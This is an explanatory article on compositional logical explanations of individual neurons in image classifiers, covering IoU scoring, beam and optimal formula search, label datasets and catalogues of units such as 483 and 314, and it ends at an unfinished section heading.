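# Neurons that respond to compound concepts in deep networks

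## What does it mean for one neuron to respond to a compound concept?

A deep neural network is a stack of layers made of small computing units called neurons, which turn the numbers from the layer below into new numbers. Training adjusts the neurons' weights until the network as a whole does its task, such as sorting photographs by the kind of scene they show. Nobody specifies what each neuron should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training. Some neurons in image networks respond mainly to one thing with an everyday name, such as airplanes. For others, a combination of names fits better than any single one.

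Two neurons from the same network show how different such combinations can be. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, of a ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes from Places365, a large collection of photographs in 365 categories. Their method returned the formula (water OR river) AND NOT blue for unit 483, and operating room OR castle OR bathroom for unit 314.

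The formula for unit 483 narrows a familiar category by colour, so it covers a brown river but not a bright blue one. The formula for unit 314 lists three kinds of place without narrowing any of them. A strong response from unit 314 doesn't show which of the three is in the picture, so a later layer with unit 314 as its only input could not tell a castle from a surgery. Mu and Andreas therefore classify unit 483 as "specialization", their term for formulas of the form A AND NOT B, and unit 314 as "polysemanticity", the mixing of unrelated things.

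### Units and activation maps

In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron combines its input values into one number. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives about 0.67. An activation function called ReLU then leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

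A convolutional unit computes this kind of sum at many positions. Its weights form a small filter that slides across the maps from the previous layer and produces one number at each position, the unit's activation there. These numbers form a grid over the image, called the activation map. Because the weights are the same at every position, the unit responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image.

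Researchers use "neuron" in different ways. Some, as Feucht and Bau note, call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it. Work on compound concepts mostly counts the whole channel as one neuron, or unit, so unit 483 is a filter together with its map rather than a single position in that map. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines "unit" more broadly, as any function that gives one number for a network input, including weighted sums of several neurons.

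Activation maps are coarse. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied another scene classifier, VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer gives 14 × 14 values per unit for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each value covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. To compare such a map with the things in a photograph, researchers enlarge it to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values, then keep only the positions where the activation is exceptionally high for that unit. The VGG-16 study kept the top 1 percent, and Mu and Andreas kept the top half percent. Researchers say the unit "fires" at those positions. For one VGG-16 unit, they cover the heads of all the people in a picture. Because of the cut-off, a label such as "unit 483 fires on water that is not blue" describes only the unit's strongest responses, not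 its activity at the other 99.5 percent of positions.

### AND, OR and AND NOT as regions of an image

Concepts, like activations, are represented as masks. Each label in an annotated dataset has a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the label applies and a 0 everywhere else. An atomic concept is a single label, such as water, blue or castle. A compound concept joins several labels with logical connectives, which act on the masks position by position. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, describe the effect of each connective: OR keeps every position that either label covers, AND keeps only the positions that both cover, and A AND NOT B keeps the positions that A covers and B does not.

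In a photograph of a lake under a clear sky, the water is green near the shore and blue further out. The mask for water covers the whole lake, and the mask for blue covers the sky and the far water. The mask for water OR blue therefore covers the lake and the sky, water AND blue covers only the far water, and water AND NOT blue covers only the green water near the shore.

AND is stricter here than in ordinary speech. "Sofa AND table" describes pixels that carry both labels, of which there will be few or none, rather than a room that contains both. AND is therefore mostly useful for combining labels from different categories, such as scenes and objects. For example, Mu and Andreas found the formula living room AND (sofa OR cushion) for two different units. It picks out the sofas and cushions in pictures of living rooms. They left spatial relations such as "above" and "below" for future work.

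Scene labels are a special case because each one covers a whole photograph. If no photograph is labelled both castle and bathroom, castle AND bathroom matches nothing, and castle AND NOT bathroom matches the same photographs as castle. So when a unit fires for several kinds of scene, its description in terms of scene labels almost has to be a list joined by OR, whether or not the scenes have something visible in common. The form of unit 314's formula is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the unit.

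The formulas also describe where a unit fires, not how the network computes its response. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported circuits, small groups of connected neurons, that carry out AND, OR or XOR (one or the other but not both) on high-level visual features. They based such findings on the weights between neurons. The AND NOT in unit 483's formula comes from comparing masks, without any such analysis of weights.

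### One name per unit

Matching firing regions to masks goes back to *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). *Network Dissection* treats the region where a unit fires as an outline of a concept. It compares that region, across a large set of images, with the mask of every concept and labels the unit with the best match. It measures the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the region and the mask share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, and ranges from 0 to 1.

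The 2020 study of VGG-16 by Bau and colleagues gives a clear example of an atomic label. It found that unit 150 of the last convolutional layer matches airplanes, although the network was never trained with the label "airplane". The training categories included airfield, hangar, runway and other aviation scenes, and not every photograph in them contains a plane. The IoU was only 9 percent, but the label also fit images from ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs. There, a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Across the layer's 512 units, the labels covered 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

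Labeling a neuron with a single concept is a simplification. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that one unit may detect several concepts, but their analysis kept only the top-ranked one. In GoogLeNet, for example, they found one unit that fires on horses and dogs and another that fires on white ellipsoids and jets. Mu and Andreas kept the overlap test but allowed logical formulas as labels, so a neuron could be labeled (water OR river) AND NOT blue instead of just water.

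### Where the concepts come from

Every name in a formula comes from a predefined list. For Network Dissection, that list is Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which merges five earlier image collections.

| Category | Number of labels | Images per label (average) | What one label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | an outlined region |
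| Part | 234 | 854 | an outlined region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | an outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels, throughout every image |

A pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as cat, leg and black. If labels never overlapped, AND would match no pixels and AND NOT would exclude none. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and left out any label with fewer than ten images. The colour masks come from a rule, based on how people name colours, that assigns each pixel one of eleven common colour names. "Blue" in unit 483's formula therefore describes pixel values, not an annotator's judgement about the kind of water.

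Mu and Andreas used the part of Broden that comes from ADE20K, with 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts and colours. The full ADE20K collection has about 25,000 images. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) that a single expert annotator outlined the objects and many of their parts. The annotator had no fixed vocabulary and added a name whenever something new appeared, for a total of 3,169 names.

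A single expert annotator labels images more consistently than a group does, but not perfectly. When the expert relabeled 61 of the images six months later, 82.4 percent of the pixels received the same label. The rest split almost evenly between shifted outlines, objects the expert missed in one round, and changes of name, such as "car" for "truck". In one photograph, the expert labeled the same stretch of ground "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. Two outside annotators differed from the expert on 58.5 and 75 percent of the pixels.

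Some later work replaces the human annotator with a model. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues took its masks from a segmentation network that was trained on ADE20K and reached a mean IoU of only 23.4 percent on objects. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) applies the same three connectives to masks from a model and lets the user add or remove concepts. This loosens the limit on vocabulary, but the segmentation model's errors enter the labels.

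### What a formula leaves open

A formula can be the best fit for a unit for different reasons. One possibility is that the unit detects a real combination of concepts. Unit 483, for example, may respond to water of a certain look, perhaps murky or green. The dataset has no single word for this, so AND NOT blue is the closest available description. The same formula was the best fit for two of the 512 units, which somewhat supports this reading. If it is correct, the unit should also respond to brown and green water in new images, and should not respond when only the colour is changed to blue.

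The unit may instead mix unrelated features. Olah and colleagues call such a unit "polysemantic". Their standard example is a neuron in the network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, the images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". The formula for unit 314 doesn't rule out a shared feature in this way. Operating rooms, castles and bathrooms seem unrelated as concepts, but images of them may share a visual feature that the unit detects.

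More recent definitions are stricter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing those activations also alters the network's behaviour in connection with both. A match between masks cannot establish the second condition. The paper also holds that a concept need not be something people have a name for, so calling two concepts "unrelated" is a judgement about human categories. A unit that looks like a jumble to researchers could still track one thing that is useful to the network.

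The label may also be partly a product of the method. Mu and Andreas report a unit with the formula cradle OR autobus OR fire escape. After looking at the images, they concluded that it detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search assembled the closest substitute from things that have them, and the compound formula may well stand for a simple feature. The search also introduces errors because it examines only a fraction of the possible formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin found that when concepts overlap, as colours do with nearly everything, 10 to 40 percent of the formulas it returns are not the best-scoring ones, so a better search would give the same units different labels.

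The scores are low enough to allow this. Unit 314's formula has an IoU of 0.05, so the unit and the formula share only one in twenty of the positions that either covers. For unit 483, Mu and Andreas give 0.14 for water alone and 0.16 for the full formula (elsewhere in the paper, 0.13), so the colour clause refines a loose fit.

Different parts of one formula can also have different explanations. "Water OR river" may appear mostly because annotators could use either label for the same part of an image, even if the unit really doesn't respond to blue water.

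## How is a logical description of a neuron found?

Mu and Andreas describe a neuron by searching for the formula whose mask overlaps most with the positions where the neuron fires. The search uses the network only to record activations. After that, it only compares grids of ones and zeros.

### From activations to a mask

Mu and Andreas enlarge each activation map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new position a weighted average of the nearest original values. For each unit n, they then set a cut-off Tₙ that its activation exceeds at 0.5 percent of positions across the dataset. Positions where the activation is above Tₙ get a 1, and all others get a 0.

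Because the cut-off is a percentile, every unit has about the same number of firing positions, whether its activations are large or small. The 0.5 percent applies to the whole dataset rather than to each photograph, so a unit can fire over half of one image and not at all in the next hundred. The mask also discards differences in strength above the cut-off, so a position that barely passes counts as much as the strongest response in the dataset.

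### Scoring a formula

The score is the intersection over union. Let M(x) be 1 where the unit fires and L(x) be 1 where the formula L holds. Then

IoU(n, L) = (number of positions x where M(x) = 1 and L(x) = 1) / (number of positions x where M(x) = 1 or L(x) = 1)

Both counts are totaled over every position in every image before the division, so an image in which the unit fires over a wide area has more weight than one in which it fires on a small patch.

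It is easier to follow the search with two more terms. A hit is a position where the formula holds and the unit fires. An extra is a position where the formula holds and the unit doesn't fire. The union consists of all the firing positions plus the extras, so

IoU = hits / (firing positions + extras)

For unit 483, which fires on water that is not blue, Mu and Andreas report scores of 0.14 for water alone, 0.08 for river and 0.006 for blue. NOT blue alone scores only 0.004, because it holds for most pixels in the dataset and the unit fires on few of them. A label that covered every position of every image would score 0.005, the share of positions where the unit fires. NOT blue is useless as a description by itself, but it can still improve a formula that already includes water.

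The pixel counts in the following table are invented to show how a unit that fires at 1,000 pixels can get scores like those of unit 483.

| Formula | Hits (invented) | Extras (invented) | IoU from the invented counts | IoU reported for unit 483 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 300 | 1,200 | 300 / 2,200 = 0.136 | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 340 | 1,260 | 340 / 2,260 = 0.150 | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 330 | 1,080 | 330 / 2,080 = 0.159 | 0.16 |

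Adding river brings 40 new hits and 60 new extras. Excluding blue removes 10 hits and 180 extras. The last formula scores higher than the one before it, even though it covers fewer of the pixels where the unit fires, because it also covers far fewer of the pixels where the unit doesn't fire.

An OR term raises the IoU if the ratio of new hits to new extras is higher than the current IoU. For river, that ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, far above the current 0.136. An AND NOT term raises the IoU if the ratio of lost hits to lost extras is lower than the current IoU. For blue, that ratio is 10/180, or 0.06, below the current 0.150.

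The real gain from the colour clause is about 0.01, which is less than the difference between the paper's two scores for the full formula, 0.16 and 0.13.

### Growing the formula

The search first scores each of the 1,105 concepts, as Network Dissection does, and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of the ten with every other concept using OR, AND and AND NOT, which gives roughly 33,000 two-concept formulas. It scores these, keeps the ten best, and extends them in the same way, repeating until the formulas reach a maximum length. This method is called beam search, and the number of formulas kept at each step is the beam size.

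Keeping ten formulas instead of one matters because the best combination may not include the best single concept. In the appendix of Mu and Andreas, the best single label for unit 32 is the colour red, with an IoU of 0.045. The best formula of three concepts is fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring, which doesn't include red and has an IoU of 0.058. A search that kept only the top candidate would have had to build on red.

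The beam search still excludes many formulas. It can reach a formula only if every shorter formula leading to it was among the ten best of its length. Each step also adds only a single concept to the whole formula so far, so the search can build (A AND B) OR C but never (A AND B) OR (C AND D), however well that would fit.

The comparison needs an outline of every concept in every image. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates verbal descriptions of neurons, notes this requirement and considers the method applicable mainly to convolutional neurons. But Mu and Andreas adapted it to a text network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with each pair of sentences taking the place of a pixel. A typical label is "the second sentence contains the word *sleeping*", which is true or false of the pair. A neuron fires when its output is above zero. They used 10,000 sentence pairs, left out neurons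 that fired on fewer than 500 of them, and added an operator that uses OR to join the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

### Longer formulas

In Mu and Andreas's image network, the mean IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept per unit to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68 percent. Allowing 20 or 30 concepts adds little more, so they used ten for most of their analysis. In the text network, the scores are still rising beyond 30 concepts.

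Units vary widely in how much a longer description raises their score. For unit 0, the appendix of Mu and Andreas lists scores of 0.075 for reception, 0.106 for reception OR work surface OR bar, and 0.107 after another seven terms, so three concepts are enough. Unit 16 scores 0.031 with indoor ice rink alone, 0.064 when basketball court and martial arts gym are added, and 0.112 with ten concepts, including windmill and fire escape.

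Some of the increase comes from the method itself. A search with a limit of ten concepts can also return a shorter formula (for unit 30 it stopped at six), so raising the limit adds formulas to choose from without removing any. A new term can also improve the score without being accurate. At an IoU of 0.059, an OR term helps even if it adds 16 pixels where the neuron is inactive for every pixel where it is active. With more than a thousand concepts available, some will do so by chance, and the method doesn't filter them out because it chooses and scores formulas on the same images.

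La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. Their measurements on ResNet-18 support this. Going from one concept to three raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of a unit's firing positions that the description covered rose only from 14 to 15 percent on average. The share of the described area in which the unit fired rose from 15 to 18 percent.

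Longer formulas distinguish units that share a one-concept label. With one concept per unit, Mu and Andreas found that 15 units were labelled "pool table" and 12 were labelled "house", and only 42 percent of the labels in use belonged to a single unit. With three concepts, 97 percent of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units have specialised functions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because there are so many possible formulas that even two very similar units would seldom get the same one.

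### The size of the search space

La Rosa and Gilpin give a formula for the number of candidates. With c concepts, three connectives and at most n concepts per formula, it is the sum, for k from 1 to n, of

3ᵏ⁻¹ × c × (c − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)

The 1,105 concepts of Mu and Andreas can be combined into about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, and about 5 × 10³⁴ of up to ten. These counts include some duplicates, such as A OR B and B OR A. A beam search that keeps the ten best formulas at each step scores about 67,000 formulas to reach three concepts, or one in 180,000 of the 12 billion.

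Scoring all 12 billion formulas for a single unit would take nearly two years if each took five milliseconds, as La Rosa and Gilpin assume. They estimate 400 million hours, but that figure appears to allow five milliseconds for every elementary pixel comparison instead of every formula.

Even the beam search is slow. In the 2023 experiments by La Rosa and colleagues, it took more than an hour per unit on a workstation with one graphics card. This is a serious obstacle to describing several ranges of activation for each unit, including the weaker ones, as they did.

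### A faster beam search

Most of the candidates at each step cannot enter the beam, and a rough calculation can often rule them out. La Rosa and colleagues developed such a calculation, the Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic (MMESH), which gives an optimistic estimate of a formula's IoU without constructing the formula's mask.

An optimistic estimate must not undercount a formula's hits or overstate its area. MMESH estimates the hits from the known hits of the formula's parts. Suppose a unit fires at 100 positions in an image, of which water covers 60 and river covers 50. Water OR river then has at most 100 hits, because the unit fires at only 100 positions, and water AND river has at most 50.

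To estimate area, MMESH uses the size of each concept's mask, the smallest rectangle that contains the concept, and the largest rectangle that fits inside it. If the outer rectangles of concepts A and B don't overlap, the concepts can't overlap either, so the area of A OR B is the sum of their areas. If the inner rectangles overlap, A AND B must cover at least that overlap.

The search ranks the candidates by their estimates and computes exact scores from the top down. It can stop once the next estimate is lower than the lowest exact score in the beam. No remaining candidate could enter the beam, because the estimates are never lower than the true scores. The search therefore finds the same formula as the ordinary beam search.

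La Rosa and colleagues measured how much computation MMESH saves on 100 random units of ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts. The ordinary search computed an exact IoU for 39,656 formulas per unit on average. An estimate from mask sizes alone reduced this to 23,602, and adding the known hits reduced it to 5,990. The full MMESH, which also uses the rectangles, reduced it to 129, and the time per unit fell to less than two minutes. The standard deviation between units was 712, so the search still has to score many more formulas for some units.

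### Searching every formula

MMESH reaches the beam search's answer sooner, but it can't show whether a better formula lies outside the beam. La Rosa and Gilpin's method is guaranteed to find the best formula. They released it in 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their search covers the whole space of about 12 billion formulas without scoring most of them. It calculates an upper limit on the scores in a large group of formulas and discards the group if that limit is too low.

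Upper bounds are useful only if they are close to the true scores. La Rosa and Gilpin get close bounds by dividing the labelled positions into unique elements, which carry exactly one label, and common elements, which carry several. For example, a pixel labelled both water and green is a common element, and one labelled only with a colour is a unique element.

Two concepts can never share a unique element, so the effect of each connective on unique elements is known in advance. OR adds the counts of both sides, AND gives zero, and AND NOT keeps the left side's count. The search can then calculate the exact numbers of unique hits and unique extras. Only the counts of common elements are uncertain, because the search tracks how many of them each side covers but not how many both sides cover.

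La Rosa and Gilpin's conference slides illustrate this with dog OR white. Each concept has two common hits, so the formula has two common hits if these are the same positions and four if they are different. Likewise, it has one or two common extras. The unique elements contribute exactly one hit and two extras. If the unit fires at five positions (a number added here to complete the example), the formula's IoU is at most (1 + 4) / (5 + 2 + 1) = 0.63 and at least (1 + 2) / (5 + 2 + 2) = 0.33.

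The search also needs an upper limit on how well any extension of an unfinished formula could match the neuron. It has the hits of every concept in every image, so it can calculate the most hits that one or two more OR terms could add. AND and AND NOT never add hits, although they can remove extras. These limits are useful only because the formulas are short. With enough terms, almost any unfinished formula could in principle be extended into a perfect match, so the search could rule out almost nothing.

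The search keeps a list of unfinished formulas, each with a ceiling and a floor, and works on the one with the highest ceiling first. Some formula is certain to score at least as high as the highest floor, so the search can drop, or prune, any entry with a ceiling below it. In La Rosa and Gilpin's slides, four starting concepts have ceilings of 0.82, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.62, and floors of 0.23, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.27. All four stay at first because their ceilings are above the highest floor, 0.31. If the search then found a formula that scored 0.65, it could drop the concept with the ceiling of 0.62, along with every formula that starts from it.

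To save time, La Rosa and Gilpin first estimate each ceiling roughly from totals over the whole dataset. They recalculate it image by image only for entries that reach the top of the list. When the search computes a formula's exact score, it also uses the exact counts for that formula's parts to correct the estimates of other formulas that contain them. The search ends when the list is empty, and by then every formula has either an exact score or a ceiling that rules it out.

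La Rosa and Gilpin tested the optimal search on 50 random units of ResNet-18, using 1,198 Broden concepts and formulas of up to three concepts. The search made estimates for about 128 million candidate formulas per unit but computed an exact IoU for only 47 on average. It took 96 minutes per unit, compared with 99 minutes for an ordinary beam search with a beam of five and less than two minutes for a beam search with MMESH. With a different set of 847 labels that never overlap, the optimal search took only 91 seconds because it didn't have to estimate anything about the common elements.

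The guarantee applies to formulas of up to three different concepts, built by adding one concept at a time with the three connectives. The method still cannot produce a formula such as (A AND B) OR (C AND D). Its running time grows exponentially with formula length, so it is impractical for checking the ten-concept formulas of Mu and Andreas.

### How often the beam search falls short

Once they knew the best formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin counted how often the beam search had missed them. The table gives their results for four networks, all with Broden concepts. The IoU values are averages over the units for which the two searches disagree.

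| Network | Beam-search formulas that are not optimal | Share of these that tie with the optimal formula | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 8% | – | – |

For the percentages in the first column, La Rosa and Gilpin count a formula as non-optimal even when it has the same IoU as the optimal one and only connects the same concepts differently. Without these ties, the figure for DenseNet-161 falls from 39 percent to about 28. They used a beam of five, so the beam of ten in Mu and Andreas's experiments probably misses the optimal formula less often.

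A beam of ten doesn't guarantee finding the best formula, however. For unit 30 of ResNet-18, Mu and Andreas report balcony interior OR dinette OR indoor control tower, with an IoU of 0.088. La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search returned the same three concepts, but their optimal search found (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior, with an IoU of 0.100. Beam search adds one concept at a time, so it couldn't start from balcony interior and add the bracketed pair. It had to form table AND dining room first, and that pair evidently wasn't among the best pairs at the second step.

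Finding the optimal formula instead of relying on beam search raises IoU by only 0.002 to 0.004 on average, but it can change the description substantially. For unit 41 of ResNet-18, the beam search of La Rosa and Gilpin gave butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat, with an IoU of 0.0687. The optimal formula is (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop, with 0.0691. These descriptions would give a reader quite different ideas of the unit, yet their scores differ by only 0.0004. The optimal search establishes which formula scores higher, but such a small difference gives little reason to believe that the unit responds to pink mountains.

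Beam search can also miss the best formula when it returns one with AND NOT. For one DenseNet-161 unit, it returned attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed, which scored 0.047, while the optimal search returned (wall OR ceiling) AND attic, which scored 0.054. The beam search formula describes what the unit doesn't respond to in pictures of attics, although a better formula was available that describes what it does respond to.

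Some exclusions have no evidence behind them. In another case that La Rosa and Gilpin describe, the beam search returned (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room. Ball pit and dining room are both labels for whole scenes, and no image in the dataset has both, so the formula's implication that the unit doesn't fire on ball pits in dining rooms is untested. The exclusion does affect flowers, because some of the dining rooms contain them.

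The beam search returned (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room, and the optimal search returned (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit. Both formulas cover exactly the same positions in the dataset, so they have the same IoU. They differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset has no examples of how the unit responds there. The second formula is better because it applies the exclusion only to flowers, where images support it. The beam search had joined ball pit and flower before it added the exclusion, and it could not separate them afterward.

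The AND NOT blue in unit 483's formula at least partly avoids this problem. Adding it raised the score from 0.15 to 0.16, which couldn't have happened if the dataset contained no blue water or blue rivers. We can't tell from the score alone whether it contained both.

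## Which compound concepts have been found in image networks?

The most detailed catalogue covers one network, the ResNet-18 scene classifier that contains units 483 and 314. Mu and Andreas randomly sampled 128 of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer and inspected each by hand, together with its ten-concept formula. They judged that 88 (69 percent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31 percent) were polysemantic, here meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

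The 88 meaningful units fall into three groups. In 50, the words in the formula are related in meaning. In another 28, the words have no obvious relation, but the places where the unit fires look alike. The last 10 are specializations, whose formulas have the form A AND NOT B.

The appendix of the same paper lists the formula for every unit from 0 to 39 and gives each unit a short caption, such as "domes" or "red things". Counting these captions gives a rough check on the random sample.

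| Kind of unit | Random sample of 128 | Units 0 to 39 | Mean IoU with three concepts, units 0 to 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | 15 | 0.10 |
| Shared pattern that no label names | 28 | 12 | 0.07 |
| Specialization | 10 | 0 | – |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 13 | 0.07 |

The proportions are similar except for specializations, which one would expect in about three of forty units. On average, the units with an unnamed pattern match their formulas no better than the polysemantic units do. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a unit detects one thing the dataset has no word for or mixes several things, so Mu and Andreas had to judge this by eye.

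Some of their decisions could have gone the other way. Unit 34 has the formula child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel, which lists three places where people sleep, but its caption is "polysemantic: beds and shelves". Unit 15 has the formula operating room OR hospital room OR cradle, and its caption gives a single pattern, beds. Someone who saw only the formulas would probably call unit 34 more coherent. The sample size alone also gives the 31 percent figure a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points.

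### Lists that replace a missing word

Mu and Andreas illustrate their four groups with two units each, using three-concept formulas.

| Unit | Formula | IoU | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower | 0.06 | related words |
| 310 | sink OR bathtub OR toilet | 0.16 | related words |
| 102 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | 0.12 | unnamed pattern |
| 321 | ball pit OR orchard OR bounce game | 0.12 | unnamed pattern |
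| 483 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.13 | specialization |
| 432 | attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed | 0.15 | specialization |
| 439 | bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront | 0.08 | polysemantic |
| 314 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom | 0.05 | polysemantic |

The formulas for units 192 and 310 are compound only in form. "Tower" and "bathroom fittings" would describe the units about as well, and a dataset with those labels might have given each unit a single-label description. Unit 7 in the appendix is similar. Its IoU is 0.057 for vineyard alone and 0.127 for vineyard OR orchard OR corn field, and its caption is "fields of plants".

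A single label can be misleading for such a unit. The best single concept for unit 106 is bullring, but it is only one of many partial matches, with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula includes bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court, and excludes football field and railing. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

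The unnamed patterns are shapes or textures instead of categories. One example is unit 102, the detector of vertical rails from the first section. Unit 321 may respond to a mass of small, brightly coloured round things, which would fit a ball pit and an orchard full of fruit, but a bounce game less well. In the appendix, slum OR toilet OR pantry (unit 5) is captioned "debris", and cockpit OR wave OR viaduct (unit 27) "dome-like things". Without the captions, these formulas would look as arbitrary as the one for unit 314.

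Sometimes a list scores highest even though the vocabulary has a word for what the listed concepts have in common. Unit 32 has the caption "red things", and red is one of the colour labels, but fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring scores higher than red alone. The label red also covers every red car, flower and shirt in the dataset, so it includes many positions where the unit may not fire.

Polysemantic units also differ in whether one concept dominates. For unit 31, captioned "pool tables/others", pool table alone scores 0.106 and the longest formula only 0.126, so the unit is mainly a pool-table detector with some stray responses. Unit 13 has no dominant concept. Its best single label, islet, scores 0.035, and a list that includes cavern, canopy, carousel and altarpiece raises the score to 0.089. The formulas can't show whether units like 13 and 314 have a hidden common feature.

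### What the exclusions remove

The formula for unit 432, attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed, describes the parts of an attic photograph other than the floor and any beds, mainly the walls and ceiling. "Attic" is a scene label, so its mask covers the whole photograph, and the NOT terms remove areas from that mask rather than excluding attics that have a floor or bed.

Unit 483's formula excludes blue, which rules out some water but not all of it, so the formula describes a narrower kind of water. Of the two specializations that Mu and Andreas chose as illustrations, only this one is a narrower variant of a concept in the ordinary sense. The other uses an exclusion to pick out one part of a scene.

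Exclusions of the second kind are common in the appendix. Unit 10 has the formula (highway OR cultivated field) AND NOT sky, with an IoU of 0.088. The unit apparently fires on the ground in these scenes, and excluding the sky removes the upper part of the pictures. The ten-concept version excludes sky three times because each scene label the search adds (wheat field, desert, field road) adds sky back into the mask.

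Mu and Andreas classify units as specializations by judging meaning, so their count of 10 specializations in 128 units is not a count of formulas containing AND NOT. With three concepts, the formulas for units 10, 11 and 19 all end with an AND NOT term. Unit 19's formula, (bakery shop OR case) AND NOT supermarket, resembles the formula for unit 483, but in the captions Mu and Andreas class unit 19 among the units with related words and units 10 and 11 as polysemantic.

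A unit can also fire on what its description excludes. As the previous section explained, adding AND NOT raises the IoU whenever the ratio of lost hits to lost extras is below the current IoU. Unit 106 has an IoU of about 0.17, so excluding football fields would raise the IoU even if the unit fired at almost one in seven of the positions removed, nearly thirty times its average rate of 0.5 percent. The description "sports fields except football fields" may therefore mean that the unit fires less on football fields than on other sports fields.

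### Conjunctions of scene, object and colour

Formulas with AND combine properties in a way that a list does not. The clearest examples come from Mu and Andreas's table of three-concept formulas that more than one unit shares:

- pillow OR (bed AND bedroom), for four units
- living room AND (sofa OR cushion), for two units
- street AND sky AND white, for two units

One compound concept combines a scene, an object and a colour. It covers white sky in photographs of streets, but not white walls in the same photographs, blue sky above the street, or white sky over a beach. Two others combine a scene with objects found in it. Bed AND bedroom, for example, covers beds in bedrooms but not beds in hospital rooms or dormitories.

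The formulas don't show that these units combine an object with its surroundings. Beds in bedrooms often have headboards, patterned covers and several pillows that make them look different from hospital beds. A unit that responded to that appearance and ignored the rest of the room could get the same formula. Telling these possibilities apart would take new images, such as a hospital bed placed in a bedroom.

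Such conjunctions are rare. The following table counts the connectives in the formulas of units 0 to 39.

| Connective | Uses in three-concept formulas | Units with at least one | Uses in formulas of up to ten concepts | Units with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 76 | 40 | 264 | 40 |
| AND NOT | 3 | 3 | 78 | 31 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With three concepts, 36 of the 40 formulas join their concepts only with OR. The only AND is in the formula for unit 12, (dining room AND table) OR fire escape, and that unit is captioned as polysemantic. The longer formulas add one more AND, for unit 28, captioned "mediterranean houses". Its formula restricts medina OR kasbah OR alley to positions also labeled building.

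AND NOT is much more common in longer formulas, where it makes up 23 percent of the connectives. The search tends to list scenes first and then exclude objects and parts from them. For unit 0, which fires on bars and counters, the last five terms exclude desk, table, home office, bottle and drawer.

These counts reflect the labels as much as the network. Most of the concepts in these formulas are scenes, and OR is almost the only operator that can join scenes. A vocabulary with fewer scenes and more materials, colours and parts would have more concepts that AND could join.

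The beam search may also miss some conjunctions, but not enough to make AND common in ResNet-18, because La Rosa and Gilpin found a better or equivalent formula for only 9 percent of its units.

AND is more common among formulas shared by more than one unit. Mu and Andreas's table lists ten of these, covering 23 units. Of the 23, 8 have a formula with AND, compared with 1 of the 40 units in the appendix. This may be because lists joined by OR have many near-equivalents. Two similar bathroom units can get sink OR toilet OR bathtub and sink OR toilet OR countertop, and both formulas are in the table. Bed AND bedroom has fewer near-equivalents, so similar units are more likely to get exactly the same formula.

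### Does a unique formula mean a specialized unit?

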